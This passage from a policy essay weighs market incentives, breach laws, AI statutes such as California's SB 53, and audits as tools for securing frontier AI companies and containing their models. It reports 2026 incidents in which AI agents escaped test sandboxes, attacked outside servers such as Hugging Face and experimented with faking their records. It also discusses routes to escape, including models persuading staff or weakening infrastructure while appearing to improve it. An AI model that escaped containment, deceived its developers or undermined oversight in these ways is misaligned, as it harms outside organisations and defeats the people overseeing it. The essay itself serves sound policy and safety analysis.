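| Networks such as Star and Pulse, which traditionally use a PIN | 3.2 | 4.4 | 1.7 | 2.2 |

Some criminals got around the chip by making counterfeit cards with a deliberately damaged one, so that the terminal would read the old magnetic stripe instead. Fuel stations remained an easy target for longer because the card networks moved the stations' deadline from 2017 to 2020 after recognising how costly the conversion would be, according to American Banker's *EMV's proving its mettle in counterfeit reduction*.

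Online fraud also grew. Gerdes, Greene and Liu (2018), in *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016*, estimate that fraud on all in-person card payments fell from $3.68 billion in 2015 to $2.91 billion in 2016, while remote fraud rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion. The total rose by about 6%. Online fraud might have grown even without the switch to chips, since Hayashi (2025), in *Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States*, found that remote debit card fraud rose gradually over a decade, with no surge right after the switch.

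The rule changed who paid. On networks such as Visa's, shops lost 7.9 cents per $100 of in-person debit purchases in 2021, and banks lost 4.3 cents. Cardholders' losses also rose, to 2.5 cents, and kept rising through 2023. The increase puzzled Hayashi, because the rules that protect cardholders had not changed between 2011 and 2021.

These results are mixed partly because the rule rewarded shops for owning a terminal, not for having little fraud. The American networks that usually relied on signatures did not add PINs, and in 2018 they stopped requiring signatures too. In 2023, in-person fraud on their debit cards totaled 14.2 cents per $100, compared with 0.7 cents for cards in the European Economic Area, where PINs are normal. Anderson (2012) gives a similar example from online shopping. Merchants widely adopted an identity check called Verified by Visa, despite its poor design, because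 it got them better terms on fees and liability. An AI company that could escape liability by installing a particular monitor would probably install it, whether or not it was the right one.

### Browser makers and insurers

Chrome's "Not secure" label also made weak security a problem for site owners. An unencrypted page mostly endangers its visitors, but the label might scare them away, which gave the owner a reason to act. Nobody can say how much of the later rise in encryption came from the label and how much from free certificates. Google could apply this pressure because few websites could do without Chrome's users. Nobody has quite the same power over frontier AI companies, although the cloud companies that rent them computers may come close.

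Insurance can weaken the incentive to take care. Target's breach had cost $252 million by the end of 2014, but insurers paid $90 million of it, according to Mintz's *Target data breach price tag 252 million and counting* (2015). Insurers improve security only if they demand precautions in return. After ransomware claims rose around 2020, many of them began to require multifactor authentication. In 2022 Travelers went to court to cancel an electronics manufacturer's policy, saying the company had misstated its use of multifactor authentication, and the manufacturer agreed to the cancellation. It's hard to measure how much these demands improved security, because fear of ransomware was also leading companies to buy the same protection.

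Insurers are least helpful with the largest risks. Since 2023, Lloyd's of London has required its members' standalone cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks severe enough to cripple a country. Insurers also base prices on past claims, and escaped models have led to hardly any. An insurer might usefully require an AI company to check a test environment for open connections, as Anthropic now requires its testers to do. But it is much less likely to cover a disaster that could bankrupt both the company and the insurer.

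### What an AI company would lose

Stealing a model's weights hurts the company that trained it, but some of the harm would fall on others. Jeffrey's research group removed the safety training from Llama 2, one of Meta's openly released models, for a few hundred dollars. A thief could presumably do the same to stolen weights and then use the model for hacking or weapons research. Most of the victims would have no connection to the company.

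Jeffrey thinks existing incentives could get companies to SL3, and some perhaps to SL4, but not to SL5. This fits Gordon and Loeb's model, in which a company pays for protection only up to the point where its own losses justify it. If a state used a stolen model for weapons, most of the loss would fall on others.

The incentive to contain models is weaker still. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they took Hugging Face's data, and OpenAI still had its model. Courts could correct this for ordinary damage by making the developer pay, but not for a catastrophe. A hypothetical company worth $100 billion that caused $10 trillion in damage could pay for at most 1% of it. However strict the law is, the company would have no financial reason to worry about the other 99%.

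The people who run AI companies have motives besides money, because they would face the same catastrophe as everyone else. Several have said publicly that they fear one. Still, an executive who thinks a competitor would cause the disaster anyway may see little point in slowing down.

### The cost of security in a race

Jeffrey guesses that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's budget. If two companies have equal budgets and only one pays for SL5, the other has 50% more to spend on everything else. He calls this a "tragedy of the commons", the economist's term for a situation in which everyone has a reason to overuse a shared resource. He expects that even if a few companies did the right thing, others would not, and thieves could target those companies instead.

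Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks AI companies' safety practices, is more concerned about lost time. He argues that SL5 would slow development, so a company that adopted it alone would become less competitive, except perhaps in winning US government work. He concludes that strong security requires coordination. The companies' published policies for powerful AI aimed only for about SL3 or SL4, which he considers very inadequate. If a competitor could immediately steal a model that greatly speeds up AI research, the model's developer could not put safety first without falling behind.

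The policies he quotes also had escape clauses, though the companies may have revised them since. OpenAI could relax its safeguards if a competitor released a dangerous model without comparable ones, provided that OpenAI said so publicly, did not meaningfully increase the overall risk and stayed more protective than the competitor. Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Anthropic reserved the right to lower its required safeguards if another company went ahead without them, arguing that its contribution to the risk would then be small. It would have to acknowledge the risk and press the US government to act. Anthropic's reasoning is fair for one company, but every company could use it, and if they all did, none would have the safeguards.

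Coordination is difficult partly because companies can't see each other's security. Stein-Perlman points out that a company can't simply demonstrate its security level even if it wants to, so its competitors will reasonably suspect it of cutting corners. Those competitors face the same problem as used-car buyers. He suggests each company should at least state what security it would consider appropriate if it had no competitors, and admit when it falls short of that.

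Both arguments depend on the cost of SL5, which nobody knows well. Jeffrey says his estimate is not well calibrated, and Stein-Perlman is relaying impressions from conversations with security specialists. He also expects AI to do much of the security work eventually, which could make it cheaper. OpenAI has since accepted a monitoring cost of roughly 20% on the models it covers and moved its frontier training offline, without waiting for its competitors to agree, so competition doesn't rule out every expensive measure. But OpenAI acted after a public embarrassment, and SL5 would mostly protect against thefts that the public might never hear about.

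*Hot Take*, a forum post, argues that better security could make the AI race worse. If anyone could steal a finished model, there would be little profit in building one, whereas a company with perfect security could keep all the profit. The main difficulty, which the post mentions, is that investors put $40 billion into OpenAI in one round even though states could almost certainly steal its models. Investors may reasonably think that a company can earn a lot before a thief catches up, or that a thief would lack the computers to serve as many customers. The post leaves out misuse, one of the main reasons to prevent theft. Its warning that security alone won't slow a race is fair, but that is a weak reason to leave the weights exposed.

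### Customers, courts, shareholders and governments

Customers can punish a careless company when they feel the harm themselves. Target's profit fell by 46% and its revenue by 5.3% in the quarter of its breach, Good Morning America reported. Businesses that give an AI company their private data have a similar reason to care about intruders. They have less reason to care whether a model under test breaks into a stranger's server, and many of them want models with more access to the internet and to their own systems. Customer pressure will therefore probably do more to keep intruders out than to keep models contained.

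Lawsuits have been a disappointing remedy for data breaches. In 2015 the law firm Mintz observed that private plaintiffs had had "scant success" in proving or recovering damages. A company hacked by an AI agent should have a better case than a shopper whose card number leaked, because it can show a particular intrusion and what the cleanup cost. But it has to know that it was hacked and whom to sue. Hugging Face could not identify the model at first, and at least two of Anthropic's victims noticed nothing until Anthropic told them.

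Shareholders can push a company toward stronger security or away from it. MPR News reported in *The Target data breach, one year later* (2014) that Target hired a new chief information officer and a new security chief after its breach, and had a new chief executive within a year. Other executives probably noticed. But the breach's net cost of $162 million was less than a quarter of 1% of Target's annual sales, and TJX's share price recovered soon after its own breach. Investors in an AI company would lose far more if its weights lost their value, so they have good reason to ask about theft. But they also want growth, and a long pause for containment costs them money immediately.

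Fear of government action may be the strongest of these pressures to contain models. A government can restrict a whole industry, so a company that helps prevent a scandal protects its own business as well as the public. This may be part of why OpenAI asked Congress to make every company report when a model gets around security controls. No company can impose such a rule on its competitors by itself. In *Securing the Frontier*, Megan Stifel blames the poor state of preparation partly on a lack of meaningful incentives to build security in from the outset. Fear of new laws provides some incentive, but only while companies believe a government will act.

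## What laws and standards changed

Governments and industries have often tried to make companies take more care than their own interest requires. They have certified products for government buyers, made companies disclose breaches, set minimum requirements and enforced private standards by contract. In computing the results were modest and often late, but they give some idea of what to expect from the new laws on frontier AI.

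### The Orange Book

The US Defense Department published the Orange Book in August 1983, hoping that government purchasing would lead vendors to build safer computers. Vendors submitted products, and government evaluators decided which security class each one met. The requirements for class C2 included separate logins and a record of what each user did. From class B1 upwards, systems also had to label information by secrecy and stop programs from copying secret data where people without clearance could read it. The top class, A1, required a formally verified design.

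Lipner reviewed the Orange Book before its release and later helped run Microsoft's security reform. In *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (2015), he reports that the government expected vendors to reach C2 quickly and then move up to higher ratings, but few did. Of the 76 evaluations completed between 1984 and 1998, only 15 were at B2 or above, and some of those were repeat evaluations of the same products.

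Evaluators and vendors disagreed about what the criteria meant. An early draft of the criteria named RACF, an IBM security product, as an example of C2, but RACF earned only C1 in 1984, apparently because it did not guarantee that new files were free of old data. Evaluators also demanded design documents that the criteria did not clearly require for the lower classes, so vendors hired people to write documents that their own engineers did not use. This slowed evaluations. Windows NT 4.0 went on sale in 1996 but did not get its C2 rating until December 1999, less than three months before Windows 2000 replaced it.

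The market for the higher classes was also tiny. Businesses did not want secrecy labels, and in a Navy experiment, a message system built on the same principles was almost unusable. Digital Equipment, then a leading computer maker, cancelled its high-security evaluation in 1990 because too few customers would buy the product. According to Schaefer, in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*, the classes were explicitly meant for standalone computers, but by the 1990s the dangerous attacks came over networks.

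The programme did better once its requirements were less demanding. A 1987 policy required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems by 1992, and completed evaluations rose from four in 1990 to 17 in 1994. Most big vendors added the C2 features, which are now common, though Lipner thinks they might have done so anyway. When independent researchers later began looking for flaws in commercial products, evaluated products did no better than others. Lipner concludes that the programme's costs probably outweighed its benefits. Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, is slightly more positive about security standards and testing in general, calling them "at best a partial success" (Baker, in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*).

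The US government was a major computer buyer in the 1980s, but it could not use the Orange Book to change what vendors built for other customers. AI companies probably depend less on government business than those vendors did, so government contracts may not make them secure.

### Breach notification

Disclosure laws require less of companies. In April 2002 somebody broke into a California state payroll database, and the state took weeks to tell the employees whose details were in it. A California law in force since July 2003 requires organisations to tell residents when somebody takes certain unencrypted personal data. Other states copied it, the last being Alabama in 2018. These laws let people protect themselves, for instance by freezing their credit. They also give companies a reason to avoid breaches, because companies can no longer keep breaches quiet.

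*Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011), by Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti, estimated that state disclosure laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average. The researchers used identity theft reports to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009. Because states adopted their laws in different years, they could compare changes in states that had just adopted one with changes in states that had not, while allowing for lasting differences between states and for nationwide trends.

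That is a small gain. According to the study, breaches caused at most about 35% of identity thefts with a known cause, so the fall in all identity theft was perhaps 2%. The true effect may be somewhat larger. National companies that had to notify Californians often notified everyone, so states without a law benefited too, and people who receive a notice may be more likely to report a theft. But even twice the estimated effect would leave most identity theft in place, and learning about a breach doesn't oblige anyone to fix its cause.

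The laws also informed the public, a benefit the study did not measure. Much of what the public knows about breaches comes from notices that companies had to send. California requires notice even if a breach affects only one resident, however small the loss.

### Passwords, pipelines and products

After the Mirai attacks of 2016, California passed a law requiring makers of connected devices to give each one a unique password or make the owner set a new one before using it. The law took effect in January 2020. In April 2024, the UK banned shared default passwords and made manufacturers say how long they would provide security updates. These minimum requirements are clear and cheap to follow, but they apply only to new products sold in those places, which helps explain why botnets descended from Mirai were still growing in 2025.

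The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act goes much further. It covers most hardware and software that can connect to a network, including the cheap cameras that nobody maintains. Under its timetable, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited flaws since 11 September 2026, with a first warning due within 24 hours. From 11 December 2027, the products they sell must also have secure default settings and no known exploitable flaws, and manufacturers must normally provide security updates for at least five years. The largest fine is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It is too early to know how well the Act will work.

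The United States regulated pipeline security much faster. On 7 May 2021, Colonial Pipeline shut down the main fuel pipeline to the East Coast after criminals encrypted its business computers. The criminals got in through an old remote-access account without multifactor authentication. Until then, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which oversees pipeline security, had relied on voluntary guidelines. Three weeks later, it ordered operators to report cyber incidents within 12 hours and to name someone it could reach at any time. In July it added technical requirements.

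Operators complained that the technical rules were too rigid for industrial equipment, and in 2022 the TSA rewrote them to specify results and let companies choose the methods. It also extended the reporting deadline from 12 hours to 24. It did not propose a permanent rule until November 2024. Operators report incidents confidentially, so it is hard to tell whether pipelines became safer.

| Shock | Rule | In effect | Delay |
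|---|---|---|---|
| California payroll break-in, April 2002 | California's breach-notification law | July 2003 | 15 months |
| Mirai, September 2016 | California's password rule | January 2020 | 40 months |
| Mirai, September 2016 | UK password ban | April 2024 | 91 months |
| Mirai, September 2016 | Main duties of the Cyber Resilience Act | December 2027 | 135 months |
| Colonial Pipeline, May 2021 | First TSA directive | May 2021 | 3 weeks |

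The European figure slightly overstates the delay, because Mirai was only one of the reasons for that law. It took a shock for the TSA to act, but it was still far quicker than any legislature, mainly because it already had the power to issue emergency orders and did not need a new law.

### The card industry's standard

Private standards can be as strict as laws if the body behind them can exclude those who don't comply. The big card networks published a common security standard in December 2004. It has 12 groups of requirements, and a shop that ignores them risks fines or losing the ability to take cards.

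The standard's best result may be the end of WEP, the broken Wi-Fi encryption that let thieves into TJX. The standard banned new WEP networks from April 2009 and existing ones after June 2010. The second deadline came nine years after researchers broke WEP, but the ban forced shops to replace old equipment, which new technical standards had not done.

Compliance checks were the weak point. Target passed its assessment in September 2013, about two months before criminals began stealing its customers' card data. The RAND study *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) reports that some of the scanning tools used to certify shops missed known flaws, so shops with serious weaknesses received certificates.

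The same study compares security rules in several American industries and finds that they can weaken in many ways. The number of investigators of health data breaches fell 30% between 2010 and 2023, while their caseload grew sharply. The government did not update its cybersecurity guidance for dangerous chemical plants for more than a decade, and its legal power to enforce those rules expired in 2023. The electricity industry's rules were voluntary for years, and some utilities ignored them until Congress made them enforceable in 2005. Mitch and colleagues acknowledge that there was too little public data to tell which system produced the best security.

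### What the AI laws require

California passed its AI law, SB 53, before a serious escape had occurred in the state. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, after vetoing a broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024. An analysis for the California State Assembly described SB 53 as much narrower than SB 1047 and "very light-touch". New York followed with the RAISE Act, and Illinois has since enacted its own law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

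| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Security | Publish and follow a plan that covers protecting unreleased weights | Much the same | "Adequate" protection for the most capable models |
| Reporting deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | "Without undue delay" |
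| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general, with a new state office | The European Commission's AI Office |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) applies the security duty to companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must describe how they protect unreleased weights and how they manage the risks of using models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. But the law sets no minimum level of security, so a company could promise something close to SL2 and comply by keeping that promise.

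A company can no longer ignore its own plan without legal risk, which is an improvement on purely voluntary policies. But that risk also gives companies a reason to write vague plans. They can weaken a plan later if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. For the smallest company covered by the security duty, the maximum fine for one violation is about 0.2% of a year's revenue.

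There may already have been a first test of whether these promises have force. In September, Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had committed to, including on loss of control.

New York's version has some advantages. The law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) that the new office, part of the state's financial regulator, can write further rules, including on what companies must publish after an incident. The office could fix some gaps this way without waiting for the legislature. The law was not yet in force when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

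### Why the Hugging Face attack probably fell below the threshold

Companies in California must report a "critical safety incident", which SB 53 defines in four ways:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" causes actual harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

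Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable risk that a model will help to kill or badly injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property losses, in a single incident. The July attack injured nobody, no known estimate of the damage comes near $1 billion, and nobody stole OpenAI's weights.

That leaves deception. A prosecutor could argue that the agents deceived OpenAI, because they exploited hidden flaws in its systems and some experimented with faking their records. OpenAI could reply that breaking into a server is not deception, or that it was running a hacking test with the models' safeguards off. The second reply is weaker because the test was meant to bring out hacking of assigned targets, not attacks on OpenAI's own controls. It would be hardest to prove that the behaviour showed a materially greater risk of a catastrophe. The Institute for Law & AI finds it possible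 that the breach meets one or more parts of this definition but "far less clear" that it meets them all.

Under the California law, a single injury is enough to require a report in two of the incident categories, and the deception category requires no damage. Time magazine's *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) simplifies this a little when it says that companies must report only incidents that risk passing the 50-person or $1 billion threshold. Even so, none of the summer's breakouts triggered the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

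California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, told Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both California bills, thinks it was a mistake that the law did not cover the hack, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, said that the version the legislature passed would have required disclosure, but that the governor signed a weaker one after lobbying by OpenAI and others.

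A lower reporting threshold would have helped only if the deadline was also short. If OpenAI had been required to report what its on-call staff understood on 27 June, when agents were already moving around its research network, a 15-day deadline would have fallen on 12 July, after the agents had started running commands on Hugging Face's servers. New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 30 June, eight days before the agents got out again. A report alone would not have stopped the test, but someone senior would have had to read it, and OpenAI's leaders lacked that information.

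The public might still have heard nothing, because California exempts these reports from its public records law and will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027. People learned much more from OpenAI's voluntary announcement than they would have under the law.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November, alleging that a lack of safeguards led to the hack (LAist, *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack*, 2026). A court may therefore examine OpenAI's precautions, even though the company probably had no duty to report their failure.

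### Europe's lower threshold

The EU AI Act defines a serious incident more broadly, including serious harm to property or to a person's health, with no threshold like $1 billion. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed a voluntary code of practice that adds detail to the Act, and Meta rejected it. Signatories should send a first report within five days of learning that a model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, and within two days if it seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. They should also state which kinds of attacker, including insiders, their security is meant to stop.

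The July attack looks much more like an incident under the European rules than under California's. It is less clear how far the European rules apply to models not yet on the European market, and most of the agents apparently ran on an unreleased model. OpenAI uses one document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet both the Californian law and the European code. The document covers models released to outsiders, but it covers models used internally only "in some cases".

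By late August no European authority had said publicly that anyone had notified it of the summer's incidents, according to The Next Web's *AI firms debate connecting test sandboxes to the internet after breaches* (2026). The unit that enforces these rules could impose fines only from 2 August, so its inactivity in July is weak evidence of how strict it will be. But it had roughly 36 people. Health regulators in the United States struggled even with 60 investigators, and the European unit has to understand technology that changes much faster.

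### Voluntary testing in Washington

No comparable federal law exists. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard" (DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025)). The administration became more interested in testing after AI models grew better at hacking. The newsletter Resilient Cyber reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, examine their models before release.

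In May 2026, Trump cancelled the signing of an initiative hours before the ceremony, over fears that it would slow American companies competing with China. The initiative sounded stronger than the order he signed in June, which creates a government benchmark for dangerous hacking ability but does not make the review binding. An article in Just Security calls the June order a sturdy foundation that the administration undermined by leaving it voluntary.

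The June order lets companies give the government access to an unreleased model for 30 days. Longer Ramblings' *We have been warned*, a newsletter essay, points out that this access is meant to prepare for dangers after release. OpenAI's agents did their damage before release, inside the company's research programme, so even a mandatory version of the order might have missed them.

### Outside audits

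*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent experts check whether companies' claims about safety and security are true, with access to confidential records, staff and systems. Each audit would cover the whole company, including models it uses only internally.

One proposal for auditing AI companies defines four levels of assurance. At the first, which it describes as the best of current practice, auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. It calls for the leading companies to soon reach the second, where auditors have more access and take less on trust. The top two levels are not yet feasible. At the highest, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company.

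The proposal avoids some of the Orange Book's problems. Evaluators in the 1980s rated a fixed version of a product, but Brundage and colleagues say a finding about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. Each finding would state the conditions under which it holds and lapse when they change, and automated checks would run between the larger reviews. To stop companies from choosing lenient auditors, the proposal includes standard contracts, waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies, and an official body to oversee the auditors. The United States created a similar body for accountants after the Enron scandal.

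Auditors might well have found the open internet connections in Anthropic's tests, since a simple check would have revealed them. But an outside specialist, Irregular, had built those test environments, so outsiders are not automatically more careful. Few people have the right skills for audits, and a legal requirement would increase demand for them before supply. If regulators required audits too early, companies could end up with certificates as unreliable as Target's.

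### How strict the rules should be

Opponents of stricter rules have some good evidence from these older cases. The Orange Book diverted researchers and vendors into features that few customers used. One security expert told Mitch and colleagues that detailed rules can turn security into a "check-the-box" exercise. Mitch and colleagues also warn that expensive requirements could favour large companies over small ones or help foreign competitors. A rule that permanently sealed every test environment might also make tests less informative. Dan Lahav, who runs Irregular, argues that measuring a model's abilities requires conditions close to a real attack, though his company has a stake in the answer.

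In testimony to Congress in June, the head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body with six member companies, argued for strengthening existing channels between companies and the government. *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026) argues that building on trusted relationships would be faster than creating new institutions, and that too many reports could hide the important ones. The concern about too many reports has become more persuasive since then, because OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers have been sorting through tens of thousands of incidents. But the argument for building on existing relationships has become less persuasive, because the channels already existed in July and Hugging Face still spent days not knowing whose models had attacked it.

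One argument for stricter rules is that voluntary measures rely on companies' goodwill to protect outsiders from harm. Longer Ramblings adds that reports of small incidents would help governments judge how much danger to expect from later models. A reporting threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage removes most of that benefit, because society would miss the chance to learn from less harmful incidents.

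These arguments conflict less than they appear to, because most of the objections are to detailed technical requirements, while most of the July problem was about reporting. A law could require a short, confidential report whenever a model gains unauthorised access to a system outside the company. That would have covered the attack on Hugging Face and the seven runs in which Anthropic's models broke into other organisations, but not every failed attempt to leave a sandbox. Reporting would take little effort and leave technical decisions to engineers. Whether to require a level of security, such as SL4, is harder to settle. Market incentives probably won't produce it, but no regulator has yet shown that it could write such a rule and check compliance.

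OpenAI now supports some tightening of SB 53, and said in August that California should amend it to "expand safeguards" (Chen (2026), *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). In September Wiener, Bores and an Illinois legislator asked the leading companies to agree on their own safety pact (KTVU (2026), *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact*). A pact would be quicker than legislation but harder to enforce. California laws normally take effect on 1 January of the year after they pass, so an amendment passed in 2027 would apply from January 2028, more than 17 months after the attack, unless legislators treat it as urgent.

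Congress could set rules for the whole country. Democrats won both houses in November 2026 and take control in January. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), the publication Transformer judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. Hearings and subpoenas could come early in the year because they do not need the president's agreement. A law does, unless two-thirds of each house vote to override a veto. Trump said in early November that he did not mind "guardrails", but about two weeks later he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation". A narrow reporting duty seems the most likely compromise, though Congress could also adopt one in exchange for cancelling stricter state laws.

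## Where containing AI differs from securing computers

The computing industry mostly learned to keep intruders out, whereas AI containment means keeping a model in. The industry's security record is evidence about containment only as far as the same skills and habits serve both purposes.

In *AI Security with Jeffrey Ladish* (Filan, 2024), Ladish, of Palisade Research, saw a good deal of overlap between containing AI and securing computers, especially in protection against insiders. A company needs to ensure that no single employee can give away the weights, whether a spy has bribed them or a model has persuaded them. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) urges the US government to treat models much as it treats staff with security clearances. Agencies would test a model under the conditions of its actual job, monitor it continuously and withdraw its access if it showed certain behaviours.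 According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), human insiders and models acting on their own can cause the same kinds of harm, including by copying the weights without authorisation.

| Measure | Against thieves and spies | Against a model | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access rights | A stolen login opens few systems | An agent can reach few systems | The model needs access to be useful |
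| Isolation | Blocks traffic coming in | Blocks traffic going out | Many older defences check only what comes in |
| Logs | Show an intruder's odd behaviour | Show an agent's odd behaviour | In a hacking test, odd behaviour is normal |
| Staff habits | People act on alerts | People act on alerts | A model might persuade them not to |
| Suppliers | A weak supplier lets intruders in | A badly built test lets a model out | Little |

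Some protections against stealing a model's weights do little to contain the model. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has explored a strict limit on how much data can leave a data centre, which Ladish considers sensible because weights are enormous files. If the weights filled 1 terabyte and the limit were 1 gigabyte a day (both numbers are invented), copying them out would take almost three years. But a gigabyte is about a billion characters of text, far more than an agent needs to break into another company.

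Anthropic's security drive of April 2026 showed that a company can work hard to keep intruders out and still overlook its tests. A bad record against intruders is therefore stronger evidence about how well a company will contain its AI than a good record is.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 40% of companies with poor containment also have poor outward security, compared with 10% of companies with good containment. Someone who initially puts the chance of poor containment at 50% should raise it to 80% after seeing poor outward security, but lower it only to 40% after seeing good outward security.

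### Models that look for a way out

Unlike an ordinary program, a frontier model may look for another route when a sandbox blocks it, and newer models are much better at finding one. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) cites results from a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed 16 steps on average. Claude Mythos Preview, announced two months later, averaged 22 and finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a real one should be harder to take over. Still, few of the older technologies had to be secured against an opponent that improved so quickly.

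AI companies also run so many tests that even very rare failures add up. If each run has a one-in-100,000 chance of an escape and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one escape in *n* runs is:

$$1 - (1 - 0.00001)^n$$

That is about 26% for 30,000 runs and more than 99.99% for a million. Agents that leave each other notes, as OpenAI's did, make matters worse because all of them can use what one discovers. An OpenAI employee told Booth that the company always tries to patch the holes models have used, but that it is "impossible to patch every single thing" a creative AI can do.

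A sandbox usually has to hold a model more capable than any that has tested it. Schneier similarly warns in Foreign Policy that newer models will attack software written by older ones. The jump in Firefox flaws found by successive Anthropic models shows how much better a new generation can be at finding them. A company that checks a sandbox with its best existing model may therefore leave flaws that only the next model can find. The company could have the new model test the sandbox, but would then depend on that model to report what it found.

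A model might also persuade staff to help it. Ladish points out that requiring several people to approve a sensitive action works well against human spies, who can rarely talk several colleagues into helping. A very persuasive model might get around that rule, perhaps after months of friendly and useful work with the same people. He thinks superhuman hacking might be easier to defend against than superhuman persuasion, because companies can physically disconnect a computer, but researchers have to read what a model writes. As one defence, he suggests letting one person talk to the model and pass on its ideas to colleagues in different words, though he admits that this sounds like a very difficult way to work.

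Persuasion does not explain the containment failures so far. In the incidents of 2026, the models got out through software flaws and open connections, and the agent that pressed a maintainer to accept malicious code failed. Persuasion is still a reason to doubt that good technical containment will always be enough.

### Access and constant change

A company can refuse a thief all access, but it has to give some to a model it wants to use. Strict controls also get in the way of the people who work with the model. Ladish notes that star researchers, who can choose where they work, probably don't want to move to a secure site in the desert. A company that insists on the move may lose them to a competitor.

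Research systems also change constantly, and AI may soon be making many of the changes. In *How much novel security-critical infrastructure do you need during the singularity?*, Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, considers how much new security-critical software a company would need during very rapid AI progress. He borrows a scenario from the forecast AI 2027, in which 200,000 copies of an AI programmer work at 30 times human speed, doing the work of about six million people. If 1% of that labour secretly went into looking for security flaws, it would equal 60,000 years of human work in a single year.

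In the more hopeful scenario, the AIs use the company's computers much as its researchers do now. They submit jobs, and the infrastructure stops each job from accessing anything it doesn't have permission to use. In the more worrying one, they also rewrite that infrastructure, including the operating system, the routers and the scheduler that assigns jobs to machines. An AI that wanted to escape could then weaken the barriers while appearing to improve them.

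Shlegeris gives several reasons why a company might let this happen. Keeping researchers' work separate stops colleagues from breaking each other's programs, but it wastes computing power. AIs might coordinate well enough to share a machine, making it much harder for the company to track what information passes between them. New networking hardware needs new code. Rewriting old code could make it faster, though he guesses most of the speedup would come from parts that don't affect security. A company might even replace everything in a hurry because it fears hidden flaws in the old code.

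He is quite unsure how much of this will happen, and most of the engineers he consulted hadn't thought about it. The Android experience is a reason to worry, because most of the danger there was in new code, and a cluster that AIs keep rewriting would have little old code. Even in the hopeful version, AIs with an ordinary researcher's permissions could start unauthorised copies of a model or corrupt the data that will train the next one.

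### Fewer owners and less old equipment

Much of the delay in securing ordinary computers came from getting millions of owners to install fixes. AI companies largely avoid this problem in their own research. Epoch AI, a research group, calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all the hardware they use from cloud companies. Safer defaults at a few cloud companies could reach much of frontier training, but a flaw at one of them could also expose several developers at once.

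Epoch AI estimates that the leading AI developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Other people can use the rest to run models that no frontier company contains. Schneier's example is Kimi K3, a free model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that he considers a rival to the American models. Downloaded copies of such a model form an installed base, as old routers do, but they may be harder to fix because some owners will not want the fix.

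The damage an escaped model can do also depends on old equipment outside the AI company. *Sovereign by necessity?* describes how organisations with little money and outdated systems face attackers strengthened by AI but cannot use AI defences. An AI company may be able to rebuild its sandboxes in months, but the computers an escaped model could attack will take much longer to replace.

### Stopping and studying a model

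A company can put a model in the same situation thousands of times and change one detail to see whether its behaviour changes, which no employer can do with a suspected spy. Anthropic did this after its break-ins and found that its apparently best-behaved model had probably been lucky, something it could not have learned about a human intruder who stopped halfway.

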